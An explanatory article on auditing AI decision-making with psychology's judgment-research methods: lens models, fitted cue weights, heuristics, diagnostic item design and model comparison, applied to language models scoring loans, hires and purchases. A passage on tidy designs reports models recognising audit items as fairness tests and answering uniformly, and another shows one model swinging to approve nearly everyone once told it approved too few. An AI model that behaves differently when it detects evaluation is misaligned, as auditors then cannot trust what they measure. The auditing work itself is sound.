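# Predicting AI decisions by fitting simple behavioural rules

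## What judgment research offers for predicting AI decisions

Judgment research is the branch of psychology that studies how people use incomplete information to reach judgments such as diagnoses, forecasts and lending decisions. One of its standard methods fits a short formula to a person's past judgments and uses it to predict the next one, without access to the person's thinking. Researchers now use the same method on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Organisations have started to let these models decide cases.

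Suppose a bank asks a language model to score applications for an unsecured $10,000 loan from 0 to 100, then ranks the applicants by score. One applicant earns $50,000 a year, has a credit score of 680, has missed no payments in five years and has $5,000 in savings. These details come from a prompt in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), an experiment that held the finances fixed and varied the applicant's age, race, gender, citizenship and education. Could an outside auditor who sees only the applications and the decisions predict the next decision?

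In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) found that a simple rule could predict language models' credit decisions. They gave five models the same 600 applications from a German credit dataset, half of them good risks by the bank's historical rating. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of them and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%. For each model, Weller and Barkett fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the facts on the form into a probability of approval, and tested it on applications they had left out of the fitting. Given one application that the model had approved and one that it had rejected, the regression gave the approved one the higher probability more than nine times in ten. The models were this predictable even though their decisions matched the bank's ratings only 44% to 54% of the time, about as often as random guesses would.

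### The lens model and policy capturing

Psychologists distinguish those two kinds of prediction with the lens model. Egon Brunswik developed it for research on perception, though Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that his colleague Fritz Heider had the idea first. A judge wants to know something that can't be observed directly, such as tomorrow's weather or whether a borrower will repay. The judge can see a set of cues, which are pieces of information that may affect the decision, such as income on a loan form. The cues stand between the judge and the truth like a lens, and each has some relation to the truth and some relation to the judgment. The correlation between judgment and truth is called the judge's achievement.

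A cue weight is the strength with which a cue moves the decision. If an extra 10,000 dollars of income raises the score by four points, other things equal, the weight of income is four points per 10,000 dollars. Policy capturing means estimating such weights by regression on many of a judge's decisions. For example, a regression on a few hundred scored applications gives one weight for each line of the form. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace the practice to Hammond, a student of Brunswik, who applied the lens model to clinical judgment. In his 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to Rorschach inkblots, with a median achievement of 0.47.

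The two sides of the lens fit into one equation, here in the form that Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964:

rₐ = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Achievement is rₐ. Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge. G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions, so it is high when the judge's weights on the cues are similar to those that predict the truth. C measures the agreement between the judge and the truth that the two sums don't account for. Someone who only wants to forecast the judge is interested in Rₛ, since the other terms bear on whether the judge is right.

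*Represented but misread* (2026) applies this analysis to language models that had to tell truthful reviews from deceptive ones. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, all the models judged long, detailed reviews to be truthful, although that cue had almost no correlation with the truth (0.03). They ignored first-person pronouns, the single cue most strongly correlated with the truth (−0.33). A review's length is therefore a better predictor of their verdicts than whether the review is fake.

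### Formulas that stand in for clinicians

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, tested how well a weighted sum could reproduce human experts' judgments. Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from profiles of nine scores. The best weighted sum correlated 0.948 with one judge's ratings and 0.829 with the other's, and the correlations were nearly the same on profiles outside the fitting sample. When the judges rated the same profiles again a few days later, their second ratings correlated 0.876 and 0.836 with their first. For one judge, the weighted sum therefore matched the original ratings more closely than the judge's own second ratings did.

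Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the nine scores according to importance. The more predictable judge's points disagreed more with the fitted weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) likewise reports that people have real but partial insight into their own weights. Another psychologist described an elaborate method of reading personality profiles, in which some scores counted only in pairs and only at the extremes. Hoffman built a formula from that description. It correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's judgments, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91.

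Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a formula fitted to a clinician's judgments could be more accurate than the clinician. Twenty-nine clinicians had judged from 11 questionnaire scales whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a regression to each clinician's judgments and compared both with the actual diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than its clinician in 86% of cases, though the margin was small, with an average correlation of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the clinicians. Goldberg's explanation is that the formula keeps the clinician's weights but leaves out the effects of boredom, fatigue and distraction. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even formulas with random weights could be more accurate than the judges.

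Goldberg's small-sample result is probably more useful for predicting AI. Rules that he fitted on only 86 profiles still beat the clinicians in 72% of comparisons on the other 775. Capturing a policy does not take a large number of decisions, at least when there are 11 cues and a sum of them roughly fits the policy.

### Rules that ignore information

A regression uses every cue, but in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) doubted that minds with limited time and knowledge do the same. They proposed heuristics instead, which are decision rules that ignore some of the available information. Their test question was which of two German cities has more inhabitants. One cue was whether a city has a football team in the top league. When only one city in a pair has such a team, that city is the larger one 87% of the time, and this percentage is the cue's validity.

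An example with two loan applicants shows how the rules work. In this example, a clean repayment record has a validity of 0.9, a long-held job 0.7 and savings 0.6. Applicant A has only the clean record, while applicant B has the job and the savings.

- Take-the-best checks the cues in order of validity and decides on the first one that favours an option. The repayment record favours A, so A gets the loan, and the rule never looks at the job or the savings.
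- Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and ignores their importance. B wins by two to one.
- The weighted additive rule multiplies each cue by its weight, adds up and picks the higher sum. With the validities as weights, B wins by 1.3 to 0.9.

(For questions that people answer from memory, take-the-best has an extra opening step: if you recognise only one of the two cities, choose it. With a form on the table that step has no work to do.)

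*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that connects these three by setting each weight to the cue's validity raised to some power. At a power of 0 all weights are equal, which is tallying. At 1 the rule is weighted additive. As the power grows, the most valid cue outweighs the rest combined and the choices become those of take-the-best. For the two applicants, the choice switches to A before the power reaches 3, where A wins by 0.73 to 0.56.

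Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested their rules on all pairs of 83 cities, using simulated people who knew different amounts about them. Take-the-best got 65.8% right on average, multiple regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%, and take-the-best looked up fewer than six of the 20 available facts per question. The result is striking as a finding about cities, but it is much weaker evidence about people, because the test scored whether answers were correct and assumed that people use the rule. An auditor needs to test how well each rule reproduces the decision-maker's choices, including the bad ones.

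### What "paramorphic" means

A formula can reproduce a judge's verdicts without showing how the judge reached them. Hoffman called such a formula a paramorphic representation of the judgment, borrowing a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so they have the same chemical formula, but their crystals have different structures. When aragonite turns into calcite, mineralogists call the result a paramorph. Likewise, judgment processes with different structures can fit the same formula.

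His proof takes two lines. Suppose X + Y predicts a judge with 95% accuracy. Then √(X² + Y² + 2XY) does too, because the two formulas give the same result whenever X + Y is not negative. No number of judgments could therefore provide evidence that the judge adds X and Y rather than squaring, multiplying and taking a root.

The same problem appears in real data, though less neatly. Goldberg trusted regression to predict clinicians' judgments but thought that using it to explain them was probably somewhat inappropriate. A quarter of a century later, *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) studied the same clinicians again and found that formulas that include the scatter of scores within a patient's profile fit their judgments better than the plain sum. The sum had beaten the clinicians at their own task but missed something about how they judged. Jagadish and colleagues ended up with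 two quite different accounts of how their human participants decided: the power rule above, and a mixture in which people switch at random between take-the-best and a weighted sum.

### When the judge is a language model

Most of this carries over to AI, but a language model is an unusual judge because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls the draw. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature 0 the most probable token should, in theory, always come out. In practice, answers can still vary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put identical questions repeatedly to two small and by now old systems. One of them, GPT-4.1-mini, had a flip rate of 13.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature 0. The flips at temperature 0 were probably caused by rounding and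 the way servers batch requests. Some newer systems, which return a choice instead of prose, are far more consistent. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 questions twice to each of five such systems; four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so in 96% of cases. These systems also report the probability of each option, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate it.

A fitted rule should therefore predict a probability. If a system approves a given application nine times in ten, the best possible forecast is "approve", which is right 90% of the time. Two runs will agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). This is also how Hoffman's formula could come closer to a judge than the judge's second attempt did.

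A language model can score the same form a thousand times, whereas Hoffman's judges repeated their judgments only once. But *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) warns that many runs of one system are nothing like judgments from many people, because the runs scatter around a single fixed judgment. In one condition, its language model gave the top rating on every trial, even at temperature 1. A thousand runs on one application give a precise estimate of one probability, but they don't show how much weight the model gives to income. The auditor needs many different applications to estimate that.

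She has an advantage over Hammond here because she can write the applications herself. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) measures a cue's influence by changing it while holding the others fixed, and recording how much the judgment changes. Across 13 language models, a model's ability to identify a cue was a poor guide to whether that cue affected its verdict.

The auditor can also have the model judge each case without any memory of earlier ones. A clinician who has just seen ten severe cases is influenced by them when judging the eleventh, but a language model starts each new conversation blank unless someone supplies the history. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) created a "memory" condition by pasting all the earlier questions and answers into the prompt. This control is imperfect. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*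 (2025) notes that chat websites may carry memory from one trial to the next, and that companies sometimes update a system without announcing it, in which case the auditor is studying a different model under the same name.

Wording is the larger worry. Hoffman reduced every case to numbers or categories so that he knew exactly what his judges had seen. But a language model reads prose, and according to *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), its answers may shift with the order of the material, the choice of words, and even punctuation and capital letters. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which a model rejected a request for a $73,937 holiday loan written in casual English but approved it in formal English. Cases like this may be rare, since a related comparison of fluent and error-laden English found an average effect of only 0.035. Even so, a rule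 fitted only to the financial facts will miss the effect of style.

Finally, some systems write out long reasoning before they answer. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* allowed up to 20,000 tokens for this reasoning. Two of the OpenAI systems in that study accept only a temperature of 1, so an auditor cannot reduce the randomness at each step of their reasoning.

### Three questions to keep apart

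Researchers can also study a judge by directly observing physical events in the brain. Hoffman recognised this as one meaning of "mental process", but he thought in 1960 that the available techniques had so far revealed little about thinking. The equivalent approach for AI systems is mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations that produce the outputs of a neural network, such as a language model. Researchers examine the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. For example, they may train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from the activations.

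The auditor at the bank has no such access. She can find out whether her fitted rule predicts decisions by testing it on applications she kept out of the fitting. Hoffman's two formulas show that no score on those applications can settle whether the rule describes the process behind the decisions. The rule may also fail in new conditions. When Weller and Barkett told Grok 4.1 Fast, which had approved 37.5% of the German applicants, that it was approving too few, it then approved 99.5%. A rule fitted to its earlier decisions would have kept predicting mostly rejections.

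## Designing choices that tell decision rules apart

An auditor who wants to know which rule a system follows has to decide which cases to show it. In many cases all the plausible rules give the same answer, so the system's choices there don't help identify its rule. This is easiest to see with pairs, which are also what take-the-best and tallying compare. Suppose the bank's system now chooses between two applicants instead of scoring one.

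### Building the items

Designing the choices starts with listing the cues that might affect the decision. If a cue is left out, its influence shows up as noise or in the weight of another cue. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) described imaginary drugs by their efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each at a low, medium or high level. They asked language models which of two drugs would do more for patients over five years, a goal vague enough that no answer was obviously correct.

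Next, the auditor removes pairs in which one option is better on every attribute. If A earns more, has more savings and has missed fewer payments, any sensible rule picks A. Freedman and Toni kept only pairs in which each drug was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

The cues should also vary independently. In real applications, income and savings tend to rise together, and if they always did, no regression could separate their effects on the decision. The usual remedy is a full factorial design, which contains every combination of cue values. The loan experiment in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* crossed five two-valued attributes, which gives 32 applicants. A cue's weight is then the average score of the 16 applicants who have the attribute minus the average of the 16 who lack it.

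These designs grow quickly. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had a language model score 10,800 freelancer profiles against each of 16 project descriptions. That made 172,800 combinations, far more than a human recruiter could get through. Some cues can't vary independently, since a freelancer who has finished no projects can't have a client rating. Hoffmann and colleagues merged projects, ratings and badges into one reputation cue with five possible values.

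Independence is also easy to lose by accident. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave language models job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of them, the raw results shifted by 0.32 against Black applicants. But in that subset, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications, with an average rating of 2.96 against 3.39 under the original wording. When they compared names on the same applications, the shift was 0.01.

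The order and labels of the options need balancing too, because a system may favour whichever option comes first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that when models had to pick the winner of two summaries, swapping the order flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the model. An option's letter can also matter, separately from its position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an earlier finding that 43 models leaned towards the letter A even when the options were in random order. Telling a model about the randomisation doesn't remove the bias, so the auditor has to present the options in different arrangements.

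Freedman and Toni showed each pair four times, with both labelings under each of two attribute orders. Option A always came first, so swapping the labels also swapped the positions. This balances the effects of letter and position but can't separate them, which an auditor who only wants cue weights doesn't need to do.

Counterbalancing keeps a position bias from favouring one option, but it doesn't remove the bias from the system's behaviour. *CCD-Bench* (2025) rotated ten answers through ten positions so that each answer appeared about equally often in each. Answers were still chosen more often when they came first. An even split would put 10% of an answer's selections in the first position, but the share was up to 15.6%. The loan experiment with 32 applicants printed their attributes in a fixed order. If the first line influenced its models more than the others did, the attribute on that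 line got extra weight because of its position.

Each prompt then needs several runs, and three is still a small number. A system that picks A with a probability of 0.6 will produce a majority for B in about 35% of sets of three runs. Recording how many times the system chose A is therefore better than recording only the majority choice, and Freedman and Toni fitted their rule to this count out of three. How much the repeats add depends on the system. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran everything three times, and the score varied for only 2.48% of their combinations.

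A control cue is an attribute that shouldn't affect the decision, such as whether the application's reference number is even. Without one, the auditor can't tell a small real weight from one that the method produces by chance. Freedman and Toni replaced the drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of the border on its label. According to their fitted rule, the irrelevant attribute was the main driver of the choice in only 1.1% to 1.6% of cases.

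The opposite control is also useful. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in their data to see whether their analysis would find them. When they planted a disparity of 0.50 rank positions, the analysis estimated 0.48, but it couldn't distinguish a planted disparity of 0.10 from zero. An auditor who reports no effect should know how large an effect the analysis could have missed.

Finally, the auditor keeps some items out of the fitting to test the rule. The split has to happen before they make variants. If a pair goes into the fitting set and its swapped version into the test set, the rule is tested on a problem already used to fit it. Freedman and Toni separated 400 training problems from 100 test problems before making four prompts from each problem. A stricter check is to borrow test items from someone else. Jagadish and colleagues used 24 pairs from an experiment another laboratory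 had run more than a decade earlier.

### Diagnostic items

A test built with all these steps can still fail to separate the rules. It also needs diagnostic items, which are choice problems on which the candidate rules predict different answers.

An example design uses four yes/no cues, ranked by validity, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each item lists applicant A's advantage on each cue: +1 if only A has the attribute, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if both or neither do.

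| Item type | A's advantage on the four cues | Take-the-best | Tallying | Weighted additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, −1, −1, 0 | A | B (1 cue against 2) | B (4 − 3 − 2 = −1) |
| 2 | +1, 0, −1, −1 | A | B (1 cue against 2) | A (4 − 2 − 1 = +1) |
| 3 | +1, +1, −1, 0 | A | A (2 cues against 1) | A (4 + 3 − 2 = +5) |

Suppose the auditor uses 100 items of type 3 and the system picks A on 90 of them. Take-the-best, tallying and the weighted additive rule all score 90%, and they would still be tied after another thousand items of the same type.

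Now suppose she uses 50 items of type 1 and 50 of type 2, and the system follows the weighted additive rule without error. It picks B on type 1 and A on type 2, so the weighted additive rule scores 100%. Take-the-best is right only on type 2 and tallying only on type 1, so each scores 50%. If she had diluted the test with type 3, using 80 of those and ten of each other type, the two wrong rules would have scored 90%. A high score therefore means little unless one knows how often the rival rules would have earned it too. (Real choices are noisy, so the comparison needs likelihoods, but no likelihood can rescue a test built only from type 3.)

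A system might also pick A on type 1 and B on type 2, which none of the three rules predicts. A weighted sum could do this only if the first cue outweighed the second and third together but weighed less than the third and fourth together. The fourth cue would then have to outweigh the second. This pattern would suggest that the auditor has ranked the cues wrongly or that the system's rule isn't among her candidates.

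Take-the-best picks A on all three types in the table, and so does a system that always picks the option labelled A. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to counterbalance the items by also presenting each one with the applicants' labels swapped.

Few items can tell the rules apart. Four yes/no cues allow 40 distinct patterns of advantage, leaving out complete ties and counting mirror images once. In 15 of them one applicant wins on every cue that differs, and in another 11 there is a trade-off but all three rules agree, so these 26 cannot tell the rules apart. The rules all choose an applicant but disagree in only three patterns: type 1, type 2 and (+1, −1, −1, −1). In the other 11, at least one rule ends in a tie. The auditor has to decide beforehand how a rule handles a tie, and the usual convention is that it guesses. Guessing predicts an even split, which takes many repeats to confirm.

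Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011), in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, measured how much the selection of patterns matters. They simulated decision-makers who each followed one of five rules, with errors on 10% to 25% of choices, and then tried to recover the rule from 60 choices on six patterns. They identified the right rule 76.1% of the time with the most diagnostic patterns, 41.6% with randomly drawn patterns and 18.4% with the least diagnostic ones, which is close to the 20% expected from guessing.

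For every pattern, Jekel and colleagues calculate how far apart the predictions of each pair of rules are and average over the pairs. They keep the patterns with the highest averages, then check that the chosen set separates every pair of rules. The selected patterns' advantage over random ones nearly disappeared when the researchers also used decision times and confidence ratings (92.9% against 89.3%). If a language model reports a probability for each option, those probabilities may be similar to confidence ratings.

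Psychologists have made the type 3 mistake. Jekel and colleagues describe the priority heuristic, a rule for choosing between gambles by comparing them on one feature at a time. In the comparison that introduced it, its predictions matched those of an established rival on 89% of the problems. It did much worse when other researchers used more problems on which the two predictions differed.

Simulation can show whether an experiment will tell two decision rules apart before anyone collects data. The automated system that Jagadish and colleagues built runs both rules on each proposed experiment and looks for one where their simulated results differ clearly at the planned sample size. It also does not give all cues the same validity, because the weighted additive rule would then be equivalent to tallying.

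The example separates the two rules because the weights are fixed at 4, 3, 2 and 1. With weights as steep as 8, 4, 2 and 1, the weighted additive rule produces the same choices as take-the-best, so no set of yes/no items can rule out a weighted sum whose weights are free to take such values. The auditor can only find out whether the weights are that steep.

### Cues in free text

So far the auditor has known every cue value because she set it. A letter from an applicant has no cue values until someone codes it, for example by rating how stable the applicant's job sounds on a scale from 0 to 100. The fitted weights then describe how the system responds to the codes, so coding mistakes distort the weights.

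Random coding errors usually make a cue look weaker than it is. If errors account for a fifth of the variance in the job-stability codes, and the cue is unrelated to the others, its estimated weight will be a fifth too small. Cues that nobody coded can be more harmful because they can make a weight either too large or too small. Suppose each extra $10,000 of income adds four points, and fluent writing, which nobody coded, adds five. If the share of fluent letters rises by 20 percentage points with each extra $10,000 of income, the regression will estimate income's effect at five points instead of four.

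The auditor can reduce both problems if she writes the texts herself. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had one language model write product descriptions of different quality. The descriptions matched in length to within about five words and had no brand names, so neither length nor reputation could act as a cue the auditor hadn't coded. A second model, which didn't see the prices, rated each description five times from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated 0.96 with the first model's, and the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand. The hand check matters because two language models can make the same mistake.

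### Premium products and one added sentence

Sun and colleagues tested whether a sentence about the shopper changes what a language model recommends. They took 100 products in five versions each, from budget to luxury, and paired each version with the next one up. One pair has a graphite fishing reel at $29.99 and an aluminium one at $69.99. Presenting each pair in both orders made 800 questions.

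Each question appeared with a neutral statement of need and with five matched pairs of added cue texts. One text in each pair presented the purchase as a pleasure and the other as a chore. For example, the shopper had earned a small reward and felt like a treat, or was making an ordinary purchase for no special reason. No text mentioned the price or quality of either option. The researchers ran twelve models, then ran four of them again in a mode that reasons before answering, for a total of sixteen configurations.

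All twelve models were more likely to choose the premium product after the pleasure texts than after the chore texts, on average more than twice as likely. The "treat" text raised premium choices by 248% relative to its counterpart. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account raised them by only 36%. Reasoning before choosing did not reduce the effect, and increased it in two of the four models.

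In the neutral condition, the rate at which the models chose premium products was 2.8 times closer to the rate after the pleasure texts than to the rate after the chore texts. The models leaned towards premium products by default, and most of the gap between the two kinds of text came from the chore texts reducing premium choices. Comparing only the pleasure and chore texts would not have shown this.

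Sun and colleagues also tested an economic theory of how the texts worked. In this theory, a buyer values a product at α_Q × quality − α_P × price, and a pleasurable context raises α_Q, the sensitivity to quality, and lowers α_P, the sensitivity to price. To estimate both sensitivities under each text, they raised the premium price in steps up to double and rewrote the premium description at five levels of quality. Doubling the price ratio lowered the models' premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling the quality ratio raised them by 44.

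But the texts didn't reliably change the weights as the theory predicts. Both sensitivities moved in the predicted direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and text. In 12% both moved the wrong way, and in the rest only one moved as predicted. The comparison with people relies on earlier studies, because Sun and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions.

In the seven open models that the researchers examined for this, the added texts had the largest effect where the model had little or no preference without them, and the effect shrank as its preference grew. This held even on the log-odds scale, so a logistic regression that treats the text as one more cue, adding a constant to the premium option's score, would be too simple here.

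### What tidy designs leave out

Varying cues independently produces cases that rarely occur. A full factorial set of freelancers, for example, includes developers with one year of experience who charge €500 a day. Hoffmann and colleagues knowingly gave up representativeness to isolate each cue's effect, and they note that their profiles were more structured than typical real résumés. Brunswik argued instead for representative design, which samples cases as they occur in the environment that the conclusions are about.

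The difference between a balanced design and the real mix of cases matters most when cues interact. Suppose savings add ten points to the score of an applicant with a low income and two points to the score of one with a high income. A balanced design, with half the applicants in each group, gives savings an average weight of six. If 90% of the bank's real applicants have high incomes, the average effect among them all is 2.8. Both averages are correct, but a weight of six would be a poor predictor of the bank's next decision.

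Jekel and colleagues add that the choice of items can change which rule people use, because people are less likely to use a rule that the test items put at a disadvantage. A language model that sees each item in a fresh conversation can't adapt to the mix of items in this way, but it could still treat an odd combination of features differently from an ordinary one.

Models can also easily recognise tidy items as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models ranked them all equal every time, so such items show nothing about preferences. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases.

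To keep any single prompt from looking like an audit, the researchers varied the quality of the applications within each group of four and balanced names against quality and position across the whole set. The models then described a prompt as an audit, without being asked, only 2% of the time. The cues were still independent, but this was visible only across the whole set.

The bank's auditor can combine two kinds of design by estimating the weights on constructed pairs and then testing the rule on a random sample of pairs from the bank's files. Every rule will agree on many of the real pairs, so a high score on the sample doesn't by itself show that the fitted rule is better than the others. She should compare the fitted rule with tallying on the same pairs, and look separately at the pairs where the two disagree.

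## Fitting the rules and comparing their fit

Suppose the auditor collects 20 choices on each of the three item types, and the bank's system picks applicant A 4 times on type 1, 17 times on type 2 and 19 times on type 3. The weighted additive rule predicts B on type 1 and A on the other two, so it gets 16 + 17 + 19 = 52 of the 60 choices right. Take-the-best predicts A on all three types and gets 40 right. Tallying predicts B on types 1 and 2 and A on type 3, and gets 38 right.

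The counts rank the rules, but all three rules are wrong if taken literally, because each predicts the same choice every time an item type comes up, and the system's choices varied on every type. To compare the rules properly, the auditor has to make each one assign a probability to each choice.

### From a rule to a probability

The simplest way to allow for mistakes is to add a constant error rate, ε. On every item, the system follows the rule with probability 1 − ε and picks the other option with probability ε. Under the weighted additive rule, the probability of the 60 observed choices is (1 − ε)⁵² · ε⁸. The maximum likelihood estimate of ε is the value that maximizes this probability, which here is the share of mistakes, 8/60 or 13%.

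*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) warns that a product of many probabilities is so small that a computer may round it to zero. Researchers therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The weighted additive rule has a log-likelihood of 52 ln(0.867) + 8 ln(0.133) = −23.6, where values closer to zero indicate a better fit. Take-the-best, with an error rate of 33%, scores −38.2. Tallying, with an error rate of 37%, scores −39.4, and guessing scores 60 ln(0.5) = −41.6. The gap of 14.6 between the first two rules means that the observed choices are about two million times more probable under the weighted additive rule than under take-the-best.

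A constant error rate treats close calls and easy cases alike, which is often unrealistic. The usual alternative is a logistic choice function:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · d))

Here d is A's weighted sum minus B's, which is −1, +1 and +5 for the three item types. The parameter β sets how consistently the system picks the option with the higher sum. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it picks the option with the higher sum nearly every time. The best-fitting value is 0.95, which predicts B on 72% of type 1 choices, and A on 72% of type 2 and 99% of type 3. The actual shares were 80%, 85% and 95%. The log-likelihood is −24.7, slightly worse than with a constant error rate. This version makes the observed choices a third as probable, which is too small a difference to decide between the two.

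So far the weights have been fixed at 4, 3, 2 and 1. The auditor can estimate them instead with a logistic regression of the choices on A's advantage for each cue. She needs more patterns of advantage than the three item types provide, because three choice rates are not enough to estimate four unknown weights.

She should also add a constant for the option that comes first. Wilson and Collins simulated a learner with a bias towards one side and found that they recovered its other parameters much more accurately when the fitted model included the bias. Leaving out a position term also makes cue weights come out too small, even with counterbalanced items. Suppose the better applicant has an advantage of 1 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and coming first adds 1.5 to an applicant's log-odds. The system then picks the better applicant 92% of the time when that applicant comes first and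 38% when second. The average is 65%, from which a regression without a position term would estimate an advantage of only 0.62.

### Charging for parameters

Extra parameters almost always improve the fit to past choices, including their accidental features. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, namely the choice itself, which fits past choices perfectly but can't predict new ones.

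The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = −2 · log-likelihood + k · ln(n)

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of choices, and the lowest score is best. With 60 choices, each parameter adds a penalty of 4.1 points.

| Rule | Fitted parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive, weights fixed | 1 | −23.6 | 51.2 |
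| Take-the-best | 1 | −38.2 | 80.5 |
| Tallying | 1 | −39.4 | 83.0 |
| Guessing | 0 | −41.6 | 83.2 |
| A separate probability for each item type | 3 | −22.4 | 57.1 |

One might object that the weighted additive rule got its weights for free. If the auditor had estimated them from the same choices, she should pay for them. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes none of the rule's predictions, so four weights amount to three parameters. Charging for them raises the BIC to 63.5, which is still far ahead of take-the-best. (Estimating the weights could not have improved the log-likelihood here, because the rule already predicts the more frequent choice on every item type.)

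As a check on the whole comparison, the last row of the table describes the data without any rule, giving each item type its own probability. The weighted additive rule scores better than this description when its weights are fixed in advance, but worse when they are estimated (63.5 against 57.1). An auditor who estimated the weights from these 60 choices could therefore say that a weighted sum does better than take-the-best and tallying, but she would need more item types to show that it describes the system well.

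She needs this check because BIC compares only the rules she thought of. Suppose the system ignores the first cue and tallies the other three, with errors on 10% of choices. It should then pick A about 2, 2 and 10 times. Ordinary tallying would predict 46 of the 60 choices correctly and have the lowest BIC of the three rules, at 69.3 against 87.3 for the weighted additive rule. The auditor would report that the system tallies all four cues, although it never uses the most valid one. The description with separate probabilities has a lower BIC than tallying, 66.0, which would be a sign that the true rule is missing from her list.

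A rule can also win on BIC because it has fewer parameters, even if it fits no better. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) compared two rules for people's choices between products with four expert ratings. One estimated a separate weight for each expert. The other took the experts' known validities and used one parameter to move between tallying, the weighted additive rule and take-the-best. The one-parameter rule won, with an average BIC of 39.4 per person against 52.0. But each person made 96 choices, so the four-weight rule's three extra parameters add 13.7 points to its BIC, more than the difference of 12.6. The two rules probably fit the choices about equally well. That is a good reason to use the simpler one, but it isn't evidence that the four-weight rule describes people badly.

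### Predicting choices left out of the fitting

Testing each rule on choices that were not used to fit it protects against overfitting more directly. Cross-validation repeats this test with different parts of the data held out. For example, *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline* (2026) fitted its models to about two thirds of the choices, tested them on the remaining third, and averaged the results over three test sets.

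The auditor can do the same by leaving out one item type at a time. She estimates the weighted additive rule's error rate from types 1 and 2, uses it to predict the choices on type 3, and repeats this for the other two types. The rule's total log-likelihood drops only a little, from −23.6 to −24.8. The total for take-the-best drops from −38.2 to −62.2, which is far worse than guessing. Its error rate on types 2 and 3 is only 10%, so it gives A a 90% probability on type 1, where the system picked B 16 times out of 20.

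The rule's score depends on which choices she leaves out. If she had split the 60 choices at random, each part would have contained all three item types, and take-the-best would have scored about as well on the test choices as on the others. A random split shows how well a rule predicts more choices on the same kinds of item. Leaving out whole item types is a harder test and closer to what she wants to know, although it still gives little evidence about new conditions of use.

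The test set also has to exclude the data used to fit the rules. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe a dispute over whether take-the-best can match neural networks and other complex methods at judging which of two cities is larger. Chater and colleagues found that it did well with small samples but fell behind with larger ones. However, they had tested each method on all the cities, including those it had learned from, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton repeated the comparison with proper cross-validation, take-the-best was more accurate than every rival at every sample size.

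A rule can score well and still fail systematically, so Wilson and Collins recommend simulating choices from the fitted rule and checking whether they resemble the real ones. Take-the-best, with its error rate of 33%, would pick A about 13 times on every item type, but the system picked A 4, 17 and 19 times. The rule gets two thirds of the choices right but misses how they vary by item type. The weighted additive rule would pick A about 3, 17 and 17 times, which is close to the real choices.

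### How predictable the system is

The weighted additive rule predicted 52 of 60 choices correctly, or 87%. The highest accuracy any rule could reach, given the randomness in the choices, is called the noise ceiling. If the system picks A in 80% of repeats of an item, the ceiling for that item is 80%. For the 60 choices here, always predicting the more frequent choice on each item type would also get 16 + 17 + 19 = 52 right, so the weighted additive rule has reached the ceiling for rules that give one answer per item type.

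However, that may not be the ceiling for the system. The 20 choices on an item type could come from 20 different pairs of applicants. If the system picked B on three of the type 2 pairs because of how their applications were worded, it might pick B on the same three every time. Those choices would look random under a rule that uses only the four cues, but a better rule could predict them. The auditor has to send the identical prompt repeatedly to find out how much of the variation is really random.

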